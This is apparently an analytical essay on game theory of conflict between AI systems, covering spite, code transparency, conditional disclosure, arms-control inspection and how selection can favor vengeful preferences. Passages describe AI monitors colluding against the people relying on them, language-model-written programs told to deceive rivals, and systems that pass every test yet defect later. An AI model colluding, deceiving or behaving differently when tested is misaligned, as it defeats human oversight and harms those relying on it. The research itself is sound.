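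The prisoner's dilemma becomes strictly competitive when each player has a spite weight of 1. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both worth 0 to each player, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim gets −5. Two copies of Tennenholtz's program would still cooperate, but their owners would be no better off than if both had defected. Reading each other's code cannot help two AI systems whose spite weights multiply to 1, because no settlement would leave both better off than conflict.

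### When reading a rival's choices does harm

The proof assumes that a player can keep its random choices secret until it acts. Suppose A and B each put down a penny, showing heads or tails. A wins a point from B if the pennies match, and B wins a point from A if they differ. If A chooses by a fair coin toss, it breaks even on average whatever B does, so B gains nothing by reading A's program and learning the odds. But if B can also read the random number generator and predict which side A will show, it can choose the opposite side and win every round. A's security level then falls from 0 to −1.

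*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) uses rock, paper, scissors to make the same distinction, and shows that secrecy about random choices can also destroy trust. In its example, Alice can lend money to Bob's robot. If the robot is honest, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it steals the money, Bob gains $100,000 and Alice loses as much. Alice can pay $2,000 to inspect the robot first. If the inspection tells her exactly what the robot will do, both can end up better off than if she never lent anything.

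Inspection is useless if it reveals only the robot's probabilities. Bob can send a robot that steals almost one time in six, because once Alice has paid for the inspection, she still expects a small gain from lending. That gain is less than the cost of inspecting, so she won't inspect. But if she never inspects, Bob does best to send a robot that always steals, and she won't lend. Inspection becomes useful again if Alice can also lend on safer but less profitable terms. Bob then has to send a robot that doesn't steal about 88% of the time to get her full trust.

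Two AI systems that might either make a deal or fight would therefore each have reasons both to be transparent and to hide information. To prove that it would keep a promise, a system might have to show its rival exactly what it was going to do. In a fight, the same access would let the rival see which server it was about to defend, as well as any weaknesses in its hardware or software. Kovařík and colleagues note that a player in a fully adversarial relationship might refuse to share any details of its robot, or deliberately make the design hard to analyze.

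### How spite raises the cost of misreading a rival

Two equally spiteful players still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma if their spite weight, s, is below 1. Mutual cooperation is worth 3(1 − s) to each player, and mutual defection is worth 1 − s. But a player that cooperates with a defector gets −5s instead of 0, because it loses s for each of the defector's 5 points.

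Suppose A has read B's program and believes that it will cooperate if A does, but there is a chance q that A has misread a program that always defects. If A defects, it gets 1 − s either way. If A cooperates, it gains 2(1 − s) when it has read B correctly and loses 1 + 4s when it has not. Cooperating is therefore worth the risk only if

q < 2(1 − s) / (3 + 2s).

| Spite weight s | Both cooperate | Both defect | Cooperating with a defector | Highest tolerable chance of misreading |
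|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −4.5 | 4% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 0% |

Selfish players can cooperate even if they read each other's code rather poorly. Players who put a weight of 0.9 on spite would still both gain from cooperating, but each would have to be at least 96% sure that the other will cooperate. As spite increases, transparency becomes harder to use long before it becomes useless.

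If only one player is spiteful, the other can restore most of that tolerance by accepting an unequal deal. Suppose A has a spite weight of 0.9 and B has none. Under a deal in which A cooperates 40% of the time, A expects 3.12, counting its spite, against 0.1 if both defect. A can then accept up to a 62% chance that it has misread a defector. B can tolerate only a 17% chance, because it gains just 0.2 from the deal and loses a whole point if A turns out to defect every time.

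### What partial transparency does in simulations

In practice one AI system might be able to test another without seeing its code, or might know only which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities about which program it is facing, instead of the other's code. Each program also has a caution level. At 0.8, it cooperates only if it thinks there is at least an 80% chance that it is facing a program it would cooperate with if it were certain of that program's identity. Transparency runs from 0, when a program learns nothing about its opponent, to 1, when it learns exactly which program it faces.

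The study used eight programs and a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. It calculated the equilibria at each level of transparency and simulated populations in which programs that scored above average became more common. Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. At a caution level of 0.8, with signals based on how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency to cooperate, from 0.14 at a caution level of 0.5 to 0.66 at 0.9. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

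Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, because nobody gains by offering to cooperate with an unconditional defector. The populations moved away from it because cooperative programs scored better with one another, but two governments or AI systems meeting only once could not rely on that process. The sharp thresholds also depend on how the researchers treated an open problem about the length of certain proofs. Under the alternative treatment, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

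Duclaux and colleagues did not include spiteful players, but the calculation for misreading a defector gives a rough idea of what spite would do in their game. With their payoffs, a selfish player should cooperate if it is more than 33% sure that the other will reciprocate. A player with a spite weight of 0.5 would have to be 71% sure, and one with a weight of 0.9 would have to be 95% sure. In their simulations, programs with a caution level of 0.7 needed a transparency of 0.44, and those with a level of 0.9 needed 0.66. A level of transparency that is ample for selfish systems could therefore be too low for spiteful ones. The transparency thresholds come from simulations with selfish payoffs, so the exact numbers would probably change.

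Transparency also has to reveal how a program will act. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can swap its program for one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, the only stable outcomes are those that would be stable without transparency. Testing is vulnerable to this problem, because a system could pass every test its rival might run and still defect when it mattered.

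Duclaux and colleagues mainly worry about too much cooperation. AI systems that developers set to check one another's work might collude against the people relying on them, and in their model more transparency makes this easier. Spite between the systems would presumably make both collusion and peace harder, so a developer who wanted reliable monitors might be tempted to train some spite into them.

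### Programs written by language models

Language models sometimes misjudge what code will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, its accuracy fell only to 84%. Models did worse on strategies that made random choices.

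If these error rates of 12% to 16% were the chance that a program judged cooperative will defect, two players could still cooperate up to a spite weight of about 0.7. But that chance also depends on how common defectors are. Suppose a reader is right 88% of the time about both kinds of program. If half of all programs are defectors, 12% of those it judges cooperative will defect. If four in five are defectors, 35% will. A selfish player could tolerate that risk, but a player with a spite weight of 0.5 could not. Newer models probably read code better than o4-mini, but the strategies in the test were not written to mislead a reader, as a hostile system's code might be.

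In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair met ten times, and after each meeting both players could read the other's last program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some players simply to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect colored coins on a grid and lose 2 points whenever the other player takes a coin of their color.

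The deceptive players tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to write misleading code with any frequency, but they did not score much better than their opponents. In a model of which types would spread over time, the plain score-maximizers took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. The programs examined each other's code most in the first meeting and much less afterwards, as the players came to rely on what had happened in earlier rounds. Two systems deciding whether to start a war might have no earlier rounds to learn from.

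None of these players wanted its opponent to do badly. The deceptive ones misled others to raise their own scores. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, also had language models write programs in response to each other's code, but in coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where players have little reason to fight.

The Coin Game would suit an experiment on spite, because taking the other player's coin harms the victim more than it benefits the taker. Researchers could instruct some players to value that harm, gradually increase the weight they put on it, and see whether cooperation between programs breaks down before the weight reaches 1. The calculation for the prisoner's dilemma suggests that it should when the programs sometimes misread each other. A model told to be spiteful may not behave like one that became spiteful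 in training, so the experiment would be better evidence about the effects of spite than about how likely it is to arise.

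## What inspection reveals to an agent that wants to do harm

An AI system that lets a rival read its code shows the rival how willing it is to fight, which can prevent a war even if the rival likes inflicting harm. But such a rival may also learn where the system is weak, and that can lead it to start a war.

In an earlier example, A knew only that war would do B damage worth between 0 and 0.2 of the prize. If A valued each unit of that damage at r = 1.5, it always chose war, but it could settle once it knew the actual amount. Showing a rival how much a war would damage you can therefore keep the peace even when the rival likes hurting you.

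Now suppose instead that A reads B's code and finds a flaw that would raise B's cost of war to 0.4. Before the inspection, A and B are equally likely to win, war would cost each of them 0.1, and both know this. With r = 1.5, fighting is worth 0.55 to A and B would concede up to 0.6 to avoid it, so the bargaining range is 0.05 wide. After the inspection, B will concede up to 0.9, but fighting is worth 1 to A, as much as the whole prize. The range is now −0.1 wide, so no settlement suits both.

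An ordinary rival that found the same flaw would still expect only 0.4 from fighting. It could demand up to 0.9 instead of 0.6, which would be bad for B, but it would have no reason to attack.

Which flaw B most needs to hide depends on what its rival, A, enjoys. The table compares a flaw that lets A do more damage, raising B's cost of war to 0.4, with one that raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Each cell gives the shares of the prize A could receive in a deal that both sides prefer to war.

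| Rival A | Before inspection | A can do more damage | A is more likely to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| Spiteful (s = 1.5) | 0.52 to 0.60 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.72 to 0.80 |
| Taste for inflicting harm (r = 1.5) | 0.55 to 0.60 | none | 0.75 to 0.80 |
| Victory value of 0.3 | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.90 | none |

A system that values winning gains nothing extra from a chance to destroy B's warehouses, but seeing B's defensive plans could lead it to go to war. A spiteful system will still settle in either case, although B gives up a lot for peace.

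The table assumes that the weakness lasts. If B could repair it within a week, even an ordinary rival might attack first, because B could not credibly promise to keep to generous terms after the repair (Powell's commitment problem).

### Disclosure with conditions attached

B could refuse to reveal anything until A has bound itself to an agreement about how it will use the information. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, call this conditional disclosure. In their example, two countries are close to war over territory. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is strong or weak, or which of two places is country 2's weak point. Inspectors who came to assess the army would also see the weak point.

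Suppose that country 2 would win a war 70% of the time with a strong army and 40% of the time with a weak one, and that war would do each side damage worth 0.1 of the territory. Country 1 can offer 0.3 of the territory, which country 2 would accept only if it is weak, or 0.6, which it would accept either way. An earlier version of the paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, gives the condition for the low offer, which here is that country 1 thinks the chance of a strong army is below 60%. If country 2 is strong, it rejects the low offer and fights, with an expected payoff of 0.6.

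Country 2 could get an offer of 0.6 without a war by admitting inspectors. But the inspection would reveal a weak point, which country 1 could then hit in a sneak attack. If a successful attack gains country 1 0.05 and costs country 2 0.2, country 2 ends up with 0.4. So it keeps the inspectors out and fights, although both countries would have preferred a settlement. In this example, country 1 would attack for the 0.05 gain, not from any desire to harm country 2.

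Under conditional disclosure, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 commits to offering a share equal to country 2's chance of winning and to leaving the weak point alone. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country 1 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2.

Country 2 would not need these conditions if it could show only its strength. A strong country would do so voluntarily, so country 1 could conclude that one that showed nothing was weak. The difficulty comes from having to reveal both facts at once. DiGiovanni and Clifton think AI systems could face it too, if a system can prove its intentions only by sharing all the parameters of a neural network without cleanly separated parts.

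They prove a counterpart of Tennenholtz's theorem for players with secrets, showing that such commitments can sustain any outcome at least as good for each player as being punished. If one player breaks the agreement, the others share their secrets with each other but not with the offender, because a punishment may not work on someone who knows them.

Programs that read each other's code can implement this, but the code may contain the secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent put a copy of itself in the same sealed box. The copies can read each other in full but cannot act outside the box. They report to the original agents only what each side has agreed to disclose and how each will act, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else. The copies might report only an agreed division of the prize. A would then learn that B had accepted 0.43 without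 learning about the flaw.

DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had the transparency and commitment abilities this requires. They also doubted that systems trained by different developers could understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinated.

### Whether the conditions hold against a hostile rival

Conditional disclosure works only if both sides prefer some settlement to fighting. If A values damage at 1.5 and does not know about the flaw, such settlements exist, and A might agree to take 0.575 and leave any flaws alone. If A had already found the flaw, it would have no reason to sign. B also could not deter A from cheating by threatening to fight, because A would rather fight.

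A's promise also has to hold after A has seen the flaw. Suppose the two would fight if B revealed nothing, leaving B with 0.4, and a deal would give A the midpoint of the bargaining range. If A breaks its promise, B ends up with 0.1 whether or not A is hostile, because a hostile A attacks and an ordinary A uses the flaw to demand 0.9. B should accept the deal with an ordinary A if the chance of a broken promise is below 25%. If A is hostile and values damage at 1.5, the chance has to be below about 8%, because B gets only 0.025 more from the deal than from fighting and still has nearly as much to lose if A breaks its promise.

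A cheater can still exploit DiGiovanni and Clifton's own programs slightly. Like Oesterheld's program, they sometimes cooperate without checking the other side, and they sometimes disclose information without checking too. If they do so 1% of the time, a cheater can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff available in the game. That payoff is larger for an agent that enjoys the damage it does, so such an agent can gain more by cheating.

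Refusing inspection is not fully safe for country 2 either. If country 1 loses 0.1 by attacking the wrong place, an ordinary country 1 would lose 0.025 on average by guessing between the two places, so it would not attack. If it also values damage to country 2, guessing is worthwhile once r is above 0.25. With ten possible places, r would have to be above 4.25. Secrecy protects country 2 from a hostile rival only if there are many places to hide the weakness.

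### The same problem in arms control

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that might secretly build weapons and a rival that wants to check. An agreement works only if the rival sees enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it would do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection carried no military risk, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

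Neither state in the model enjoys fighting. If the inspecting state enjoyed inflicting harm, the same access would make an attack more attractive to it, so the other state could safely allow less access.

Their historical evidence fits the model well. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They reached no agreement on aircraft or land forces, because civilian factories could switch to making military aircraft and only inspectors could have checked whether they had. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had fallen. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines.

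In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept the same inspections itself. The two sides agreed to ban land-based intermediate-range missiles only after negotiators had narrowed the inspections. At one factory, inspectors used a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones. The sealed box would extend this kind of limited inspection from a single fact to a whole AI system.

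Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. That shows how much was at stake, but not how much of the spending was caused by the problem of inspection. Much of their evidence is also what officials said, and a government that does not want an agreement can use the fear of spies as an excuse. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, stresses how political judgments about inspection are. In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, and neither number came from a technical expert. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic critics are so influential because the inspections that would satisfy them are usually too dangerous for the other side to accept.

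### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations commission UNSCOM searched Iraq for banned weapons, and Iraq often obstructed it. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq kept obstructing the inspections after suspending its weapons programs because Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use them to overthrow him. His fear was reasonable because the United States was supporting his domestic opponents, and the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programs also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the hidden programs without learning about his security. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

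The claim that the inspections also helped American forces choose bombing targets is disputed. The Institute for Public Accuracy quotes a *Washington Post* report of March 1999 that American intelligence services had hidden agents and eavesdropping equipment in the UN teams for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. The quoted passage describes eavesdropping on the Iraqi military but doesn't mention targets. Edwards, in *Iraq and Arms Inspectors The Big Lie*, claims that spies working with the inspectors supplied targets for Operation Desert Fox, the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998. His essay is polemical, and the claim needs better support.

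Another link between the inspections and the bombing is less disputed. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, the two governments used an UNSCOM report on Iraqi non-compliance to justify the attack before the Security Council could discuss it. The Arms Control Association also reports that they had ordered the attack on December 13, two days before UNSCOM reported, because they expected a negative verdict. As a result, many members of the Security Council lost confidence in the inspection arrangements.

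Iraq also had things to hide. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* describes satellite intelligence showing officials moving banned items out the back of a building while inspectors entered at the front. Coe and Vaynman accept that Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons program for years after the war. The two accounts are compatible if Iraq first obstructed the inspectors to protect its weapons and later did so mainly to protect its ruler. The two kinds of obstruction looked the same from outside, and senior American officials took the later refusals as evidence that Iraq still had weapons.

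### Inspecting AI systems

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare AI training runs above a certain size. The records proving compliance could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are, and how its leading laboratories organize training. AI tools would help inspectors detect undeclared runs, but also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. A country would have to consider what a rival might learn later by running better tools on stored records. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes the same general point about small satellites and AI in arms control.

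Daley's remedy is to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected country verify what the inspectors collected and kept. He cites work that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but doesn't think it shows that the approach would withstand a hostile state. He also expects a vicious circle, in which countries restrict access because they fear spying, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and the doubts lead to demands for more access.

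Inspecting an AI system itself would probably reveal more to a rival than inspecting its training records. An attacker with a model's parameters can calculate how a small change in the input will alter the output, while one without them has to query the model to find out. DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that sharing the parameters could therefore expose exploitable information, but they do not measure how much more damage an attacker with this access could do. In the example with r = 1.5, inspection would rule out any settlement if it doubled the damage that A can do.

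### What the hostile agent gives away

Inspection can also expose an agent that wants to do harm. Suppose B takes A for an ordinary rival and offers it half the prize. If A values damage at 1.5, war is worth 0.55 to it, so it prefers to fight. If B could read A's goals, it would offer 0.56 and keep 0.44, more than the 0.4 it expects from fighting.

B might also learn how to hurt A. If each side found a flaw that raised the other's cost of war to 0.4, fighting would be worth 0.7 to A and B would concede up to 0.9, so there would again be deals that both sides prefer to war. Two-way inspection is therefore safer than one-way inspection when only one side has a taste for harm, unless a surprise attack could leave B unable to strike back.

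Other agents can also use what inspection shows. Suppose that A knows about B's flaw, so that there is no settlement both would accept, and a third system, C, reads A's code and promises to help B if A attacks. If C's help would raise A's cost of war from 0.1 to 0.3, fighting would be worth 0.8 to A, and B could keep the peace by offering A slightly more than 0.8. The alliance would not deter a system that gave no weight to its own losses. B and C could still limit the damage such a system could do by refusing to trade with it or connect their networks to it.

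A hostile system would probably refuse an inspection that exposed it. If harmless systems could easily prove they were harmless, refusing would reveal hostility. But a harmless system also has a reason to refuse if its goals and weak points are in the same code. Iraq had a similar reason after it had suspended its weapons programs. Rivals who treat every refusal as proof of hostility may therefore attack harmless systems. An inspecting system would ideally read the other's goals before revealing anything the other could attack. A harmless system under inspection would want the same protection, and a sealed box could satisfy both by letting the two inspections happen at once.

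## Vengefulness as a commitment, and how selection can favor it

A hostile agent whose code a rival can read may face an alliance against it, but some kinds of hostility benefit an agent more when rivals can see them. An agent that would take revenge even when doing so leaves it worse off can deter attacks that an agent that retaliates only when it gains from it could not.

### A threat that costs something to carry out

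Suppose an attacker gains 2 and its victim loses 2. If the victim retaliates, it loses another 1 and the attacker loses 5. A victim that cares only about its own payoff will not retaliate if the two will never meet again and nobody is watching, so an attacker who knows this can attack and keep the 2. A vengeful victim retaliates anyway, which leaves the attacker with −3. If the attacker thinks the chance of facing a vengeful victim is q, it expects 2 − 5q from attacking. It therefore stays away if q is above 40%, and a vengeful agent avoids both the attack and the loss from retaliating.

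*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) traces this idea back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling, who discussed how following a fixed decision rule can work as a commitment. Jack Hirshleifer applied it to emotions in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), as did Robert Frank in his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988). *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarizes Frank's view that anger makes people punish a cheat when someone calculating dispassionately would let it go, and that guilt keeps people honest when cheating would benefit them. Frank concluded that purely calculating, selfish people would do worse than emotional ones.

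Fairly mild vengefulness is enough to make the threat credible. Retaliation does 5 units of damage at a cost of 1, so a victim that values each unit of damage at more than 0.2 will retaliate. In general, a vengeful agent will retaliate when r, the value it places on each unit of damage to those who wrong it, exceeds its own cost divided by the damage done. In the bargaining model, vengefulness on one side rules out every settlement only when r exceeds that ratio plus 1. An agent can therefore be vengeful enough to punish an attack and still prefer some settlement to war.

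The threat works only if attackers believe it. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* describes an experiment in which people decided how much money to offer someone who had threatened to reject a low offer. Some threats demanded an even split, which was credible, and others demanded 70%, which was less credible. Seeing a clip of an angry face led people to offer more in response to the 70% demand, but made no difference when the demand was an even split. A calculating person can also fake anger. Richard Nixon called his version the "Madman Theory", and hoped the North Vietnamese would believe that he might do anything to end the war.

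### False alarms

A vengeful agent sometimes takes revenge for an attack that never happened. Suppose A blames B for an accidental network failure and retaliates, losing 1 and making B lose 5. If B is also vengeful, it treats this as an unprovoked attack and retaliates, losing 1 and making A lose 5. Each has now lost 6. Deterring an attack prevents a loss of only 2, so vengefulness benefits an agent only if it deters more than three attacks for every false alarm.

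That assumes the exchange stops after one round. If each side treats the other's reply as a new offense and the exchange lasts three rounds, false alarms have to be rarer than one for every nine attacks deterred. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* notes that Frank opened his book with the Hatfields' massacre of some of the McCoys, an act of revenge that led to revenge on the killers. Each family had every reason to believe the other's threats, but the threats did not prevent the killings.

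If B is not vengeful, A loses only 1 from a false alarm and B loses 5. A therefore gains from being vengeful even with almost two false alarms for every attack it deters, because B bears most of the loss. A developer who measured only how well its own system did could conclude that the system should be vengeful. In this example the two sides together gain nothing from deterrence, since an attack only moves 2 from one to the other, while every round of mutual retaliation destroys 12. Real attacks usually destroy something as well, so deterring them has some value to the two sides together.

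### When both sides are vengeful

Vengefulness can also win an agent better terms in a negotiation, as long as its rival is not vengeful too. Take the usual dispute over a prize of 1, with even odds and war costs of 0.1 on each side. Suppose a vengeful agent regards any share below 0.58 as an insult and would rather fight than accept it. A calculating rival that knows this will concede 0.58, because the remaining 0.42 is better than the 0.4 it expects from war. But if two such vengeful agents meet, their demands add up to 1.16 and they fight, which leaves each with an expected 0.4, whereas two calculating agents would split the prize evenly and get 0.5 each.

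An agent gains 0.08 by being vengeful rather than calculating against a calculating rival, and loses 0.02 by doing so against a vengeful one. A population of both types therefore settles at 80% vengeful, where the two types do equally well. At that point 64% of meetings end in war, and agents receive 0.436 on average instead of the 0.5 they would get if everyone were calculating. Biologists use the same model, the hawk-dove game, for animals that fight over territory.

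More destructive wars make vengefulness rarer. If each side lost 0.3 from war instead of 0.1, only 27% of the population would be vengeful and 7% of meetings would end in war. Vengefulness would therefore spread furthest among AI systems that lose little by fighting.

The agents fight because they disagree about what counts as an insult. If both regarded anything below half as an insult, each would offer the other half, and neither would have to carry out its threat. Two AI systems whose developers had taught them different ideas of a fair division, one based on population and the other on who got there first, could each have a sincere grievance and go to war over it.

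### Which preferences selection favors when rivals can see them

Economists have modeled selection on preferences instead of actions. In these models, agents act on their preferences, and those with higher material payoffs become more common because they have more descendants or because others imitate them. A spiteful agent can earn a higher material payoff than a selfish one, even though material payoff is all the selfish agent cares about.

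Heifetz and colleagues use a two-player game that also describes two firms selling similar products. Suppose the price each firm gets is 28 minus its own output minus 0.8 times its rival's output, and production is free. Two selfish firms each produce 10 and earn 100. If the first firm has a spite weight of 0.5, it produces about 12.2, partly to lower its rival's price. The rival anticipates this and cuts its output to about 9.1. The spiteful firm earns 104 and its rival 83.

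Even a little spite helps. A firm with a spite weight of 0.1 produces about 10.5, which would cost it only 0.2 if its rival did not react, because small departures from the best output make little difference to profit. The rival's reaction is worth more than that, and the spiteful firm ends up earning 1.3 more than before. Heifetz and colleagues prove that this logic holds in almost every game where players choose from a continuous range of actions. For almost any kind of bias, some amount of it in one direction or the other raises the payoff of a player whose rivals can see it, so selection never leaves only selfish players. (Owners can gain in the same way by sending a delegate whose preferences differ from their own, such as a hawkish leader.)

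The bias in the theorem need not be spite. Suppose instead that the firms' products complement each other, so that each firm's price is 12 minus its own output plus 0.8 times its rival's. Two selfish firms again earn 100 each. A spite weight of 0.5 now lowers a firm's earnings to 90, because it produces less to hurt its rival and the rival produces less in return. A firm that values its rival's gain with the same weight earns 104.

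*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes the same pattern in earlier models, in which selection favors altruism when agents' actions help each other and spite when they harm each other. In *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, Possajennikov (1999) found that spite was stable for a large set of parameters in a game of this type.

In the example of the firms, spite helps the spiteful firm because its rival backs down, so spite would not help in every hostile relationship. In an arms race where each side answers a buildup with one of its own, a visibly spiteful government would provoke its rival into building more weapons and end up worse off. Spite is more likely to help in a game of chicken, where the best reply to an aggressive driver is to swerve.

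Even where spite benefits each agent individually, it can leave all of them worse off. If selection acts on both of the firms with similar products, they settle at a spite weight of about 0.29 each. Each then earns 91, less than it would if both were selfish. But if just one firm went back to being selfish, it would earn only 90.

The theorem does not cover games with a small number of possible actions, such as attacking or not attacking. Nor does it cover indefinitely repeated games, because these have too many equilibria for the argument to work. The deterrence example shows that visible vengefulness can benefit an agent in such games too, but whether it does depends on the particular numbers.

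### Hidden preferences and the effect of transparency

Selection is much less likely to favor spite if preferences are completely hidden. Heifetz and colleagues credit several groups, including Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), with showing that selfish preferences are stable in this case, and Possajennikov reached the same conclusion about his own model. In the attack example, if only a few agents are vengeful and nobody can tell which, attackers attack everyone. A calculating victim then loses 2 and a vengeful one loses 3, so vengeful agents die out.

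Now suppose that an attacker recognizes a vengeful agent with probability t and never mistakes a calculating agent for a vengeful one. While vengeful agents are rare, attackers attack everyone except the vengeful agents they recognize. A vengeful agent then loses 3(1 − t) on average per would-be attack, compared with 2 for a calculating one, so vengefulness spreads if t is above one third.

As vengeful agents become more common, attackers grow wary of any agent they cannot identify. Once the chance that an unidentified agent is vengeful passes 40%, they stop attacking. Calculating agents then get the same protection without suffering any false alarms, so vengefulness stops spreading. If false alarms are rare, this happens when vengeful agents make up 0.4 / (1 − 0.6t) of the population.

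| Chance that attackers recognize a vengeful agent | Share of the population that ends up vengeful |
|---|---|
| Below 33% | 0% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 80% | 77% |
| 100% | 100% |

Mutual transparency between AI systems could therefore strengthen selection for vengeful ones. Technology that let two systems trust each other's promises would also let them believe each other's threats, and a system that could prove it was vengeful would have an advantage over one that could not. This effect does not require complete transparency. When Heifetz and colleagues added noise to what players could observe in their example, the population still did not become selfish.

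This result depends on rivals responding to what they see. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers the worry that making an AI system less spiteful would get it worse deals from competitors. The center expects this effect to be small, because rivals may not know what determines the system's preferences or may already have committed themselves to a bargaining position. The first reason would no longer hold if rivals could read the system's code. The second might still hold, and vengefulness would then be useless as a threat. If B is committed to demanding 0.58 whatever A is like, a vengeful A gets a war instead of 0.42.

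### Selection for relative success

Spite can also spread when no one observes it, if selection rewards agents for doing better than the others around them. Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of payoff to make one other agent lose 5, and the agents that do best compared with the average of the rest become more common. In a population of two, the spiteful agent gains 4 relative to its rival. In a population of five, the average of the other four falls by 1.25, so the agent gains 0.25 relative to them. It breaks even in a population of six and falls behind in larger ones. Secrecy does not weaken this kind of selection, because the harm does not have to change anyone's behavior.

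Mark Schaffer (1988) first developed the theory of stable strategies in small populations. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, explain that in two-player games these strategies best protect a player's lead over its opponent. An agent that cares only about its lead has a spite weight of 1, and two such agents have no peaceful settlement that both prefer to war. Selection between just two AI systems could push them a long way toward a spite weight of 1 if it rewarded only the winner. Training that ranks AI systems against a few rivals might have a similar effect.

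### Decision rules that treat every game as a contest

An agent that wishes its rivals no harm can still act as if they were out to hurt it. Hargreaves Heap and Seven study agents that follow the maximin rule in every situation, choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. The rule is rational when one player's gain is always the other's loss. They ask whether these agents do worse than agents who play a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone.

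In one of their games, each player has three actions. The table shows how a player ranks each outcome, from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and the game is the same for both players.

| Player's action | Other plays x | Other plays y | Other plays z | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| y | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| z | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Payoffs here are ranks, with higher numbers better. The only Nash equilibrium in pure strategies is for both players to choose y, which gives each of them 5. Two maximin players both choose z and get 6 each. When a maximin player meets an equilibrium player, the maximin player gets 4 and the other gets 3. A player who knew that its opponent would choose z would do best to choose x and get 7, but the maximin player would then get 8.

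In a second game, players have three actions and can randomize among them. Two players at the Nash equilibrium average 5.75, while two maximin players average 6.125. Maximin players can spread through a population that plays the equilibrium, but equilibrium players cannot spread through a maximin population. Players who apply maximin to their lead over each other average 5.95, so even a concern for winning equivalent to a spite weight of 1 can leave both players better off than at the equilibrium.

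These results show that selection does not always eliminate zero-sum thinking, but not that selection usually favors it. Hargreaves Heap and Seven find that across all symmetric games with three ranked actions, neither rule has the advantage on balance when players meet others of their own kind. When each player has only two actions, as in the prisoner's dilemma, two maximin players can never both do better than they would in every Nash equilibrium. The pairwise comparison also leaves out a weakness of the first game, which is that players who choose x can spread in a population of maximin players, though the maximin players benefit when this happens.

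A maximin agent is less worrying than a spiteful one as a potential cause of war. It gains nothing from its rival's loss, so evidence that the rival could not cheat might be enough to persuade it to settle.

### Punishing without valuing the harm

An agent could deter attacks by following a rule of punishing them, without enjoying the harm. Tennenholtz's programs, which punish any player whose code differs from their own, already work like this. People cannot easily bind themselves to such a rule, so anger has an important role in Frank's argument. Software might be able to bind itself, at least if rivals can check that nobody will change the code.

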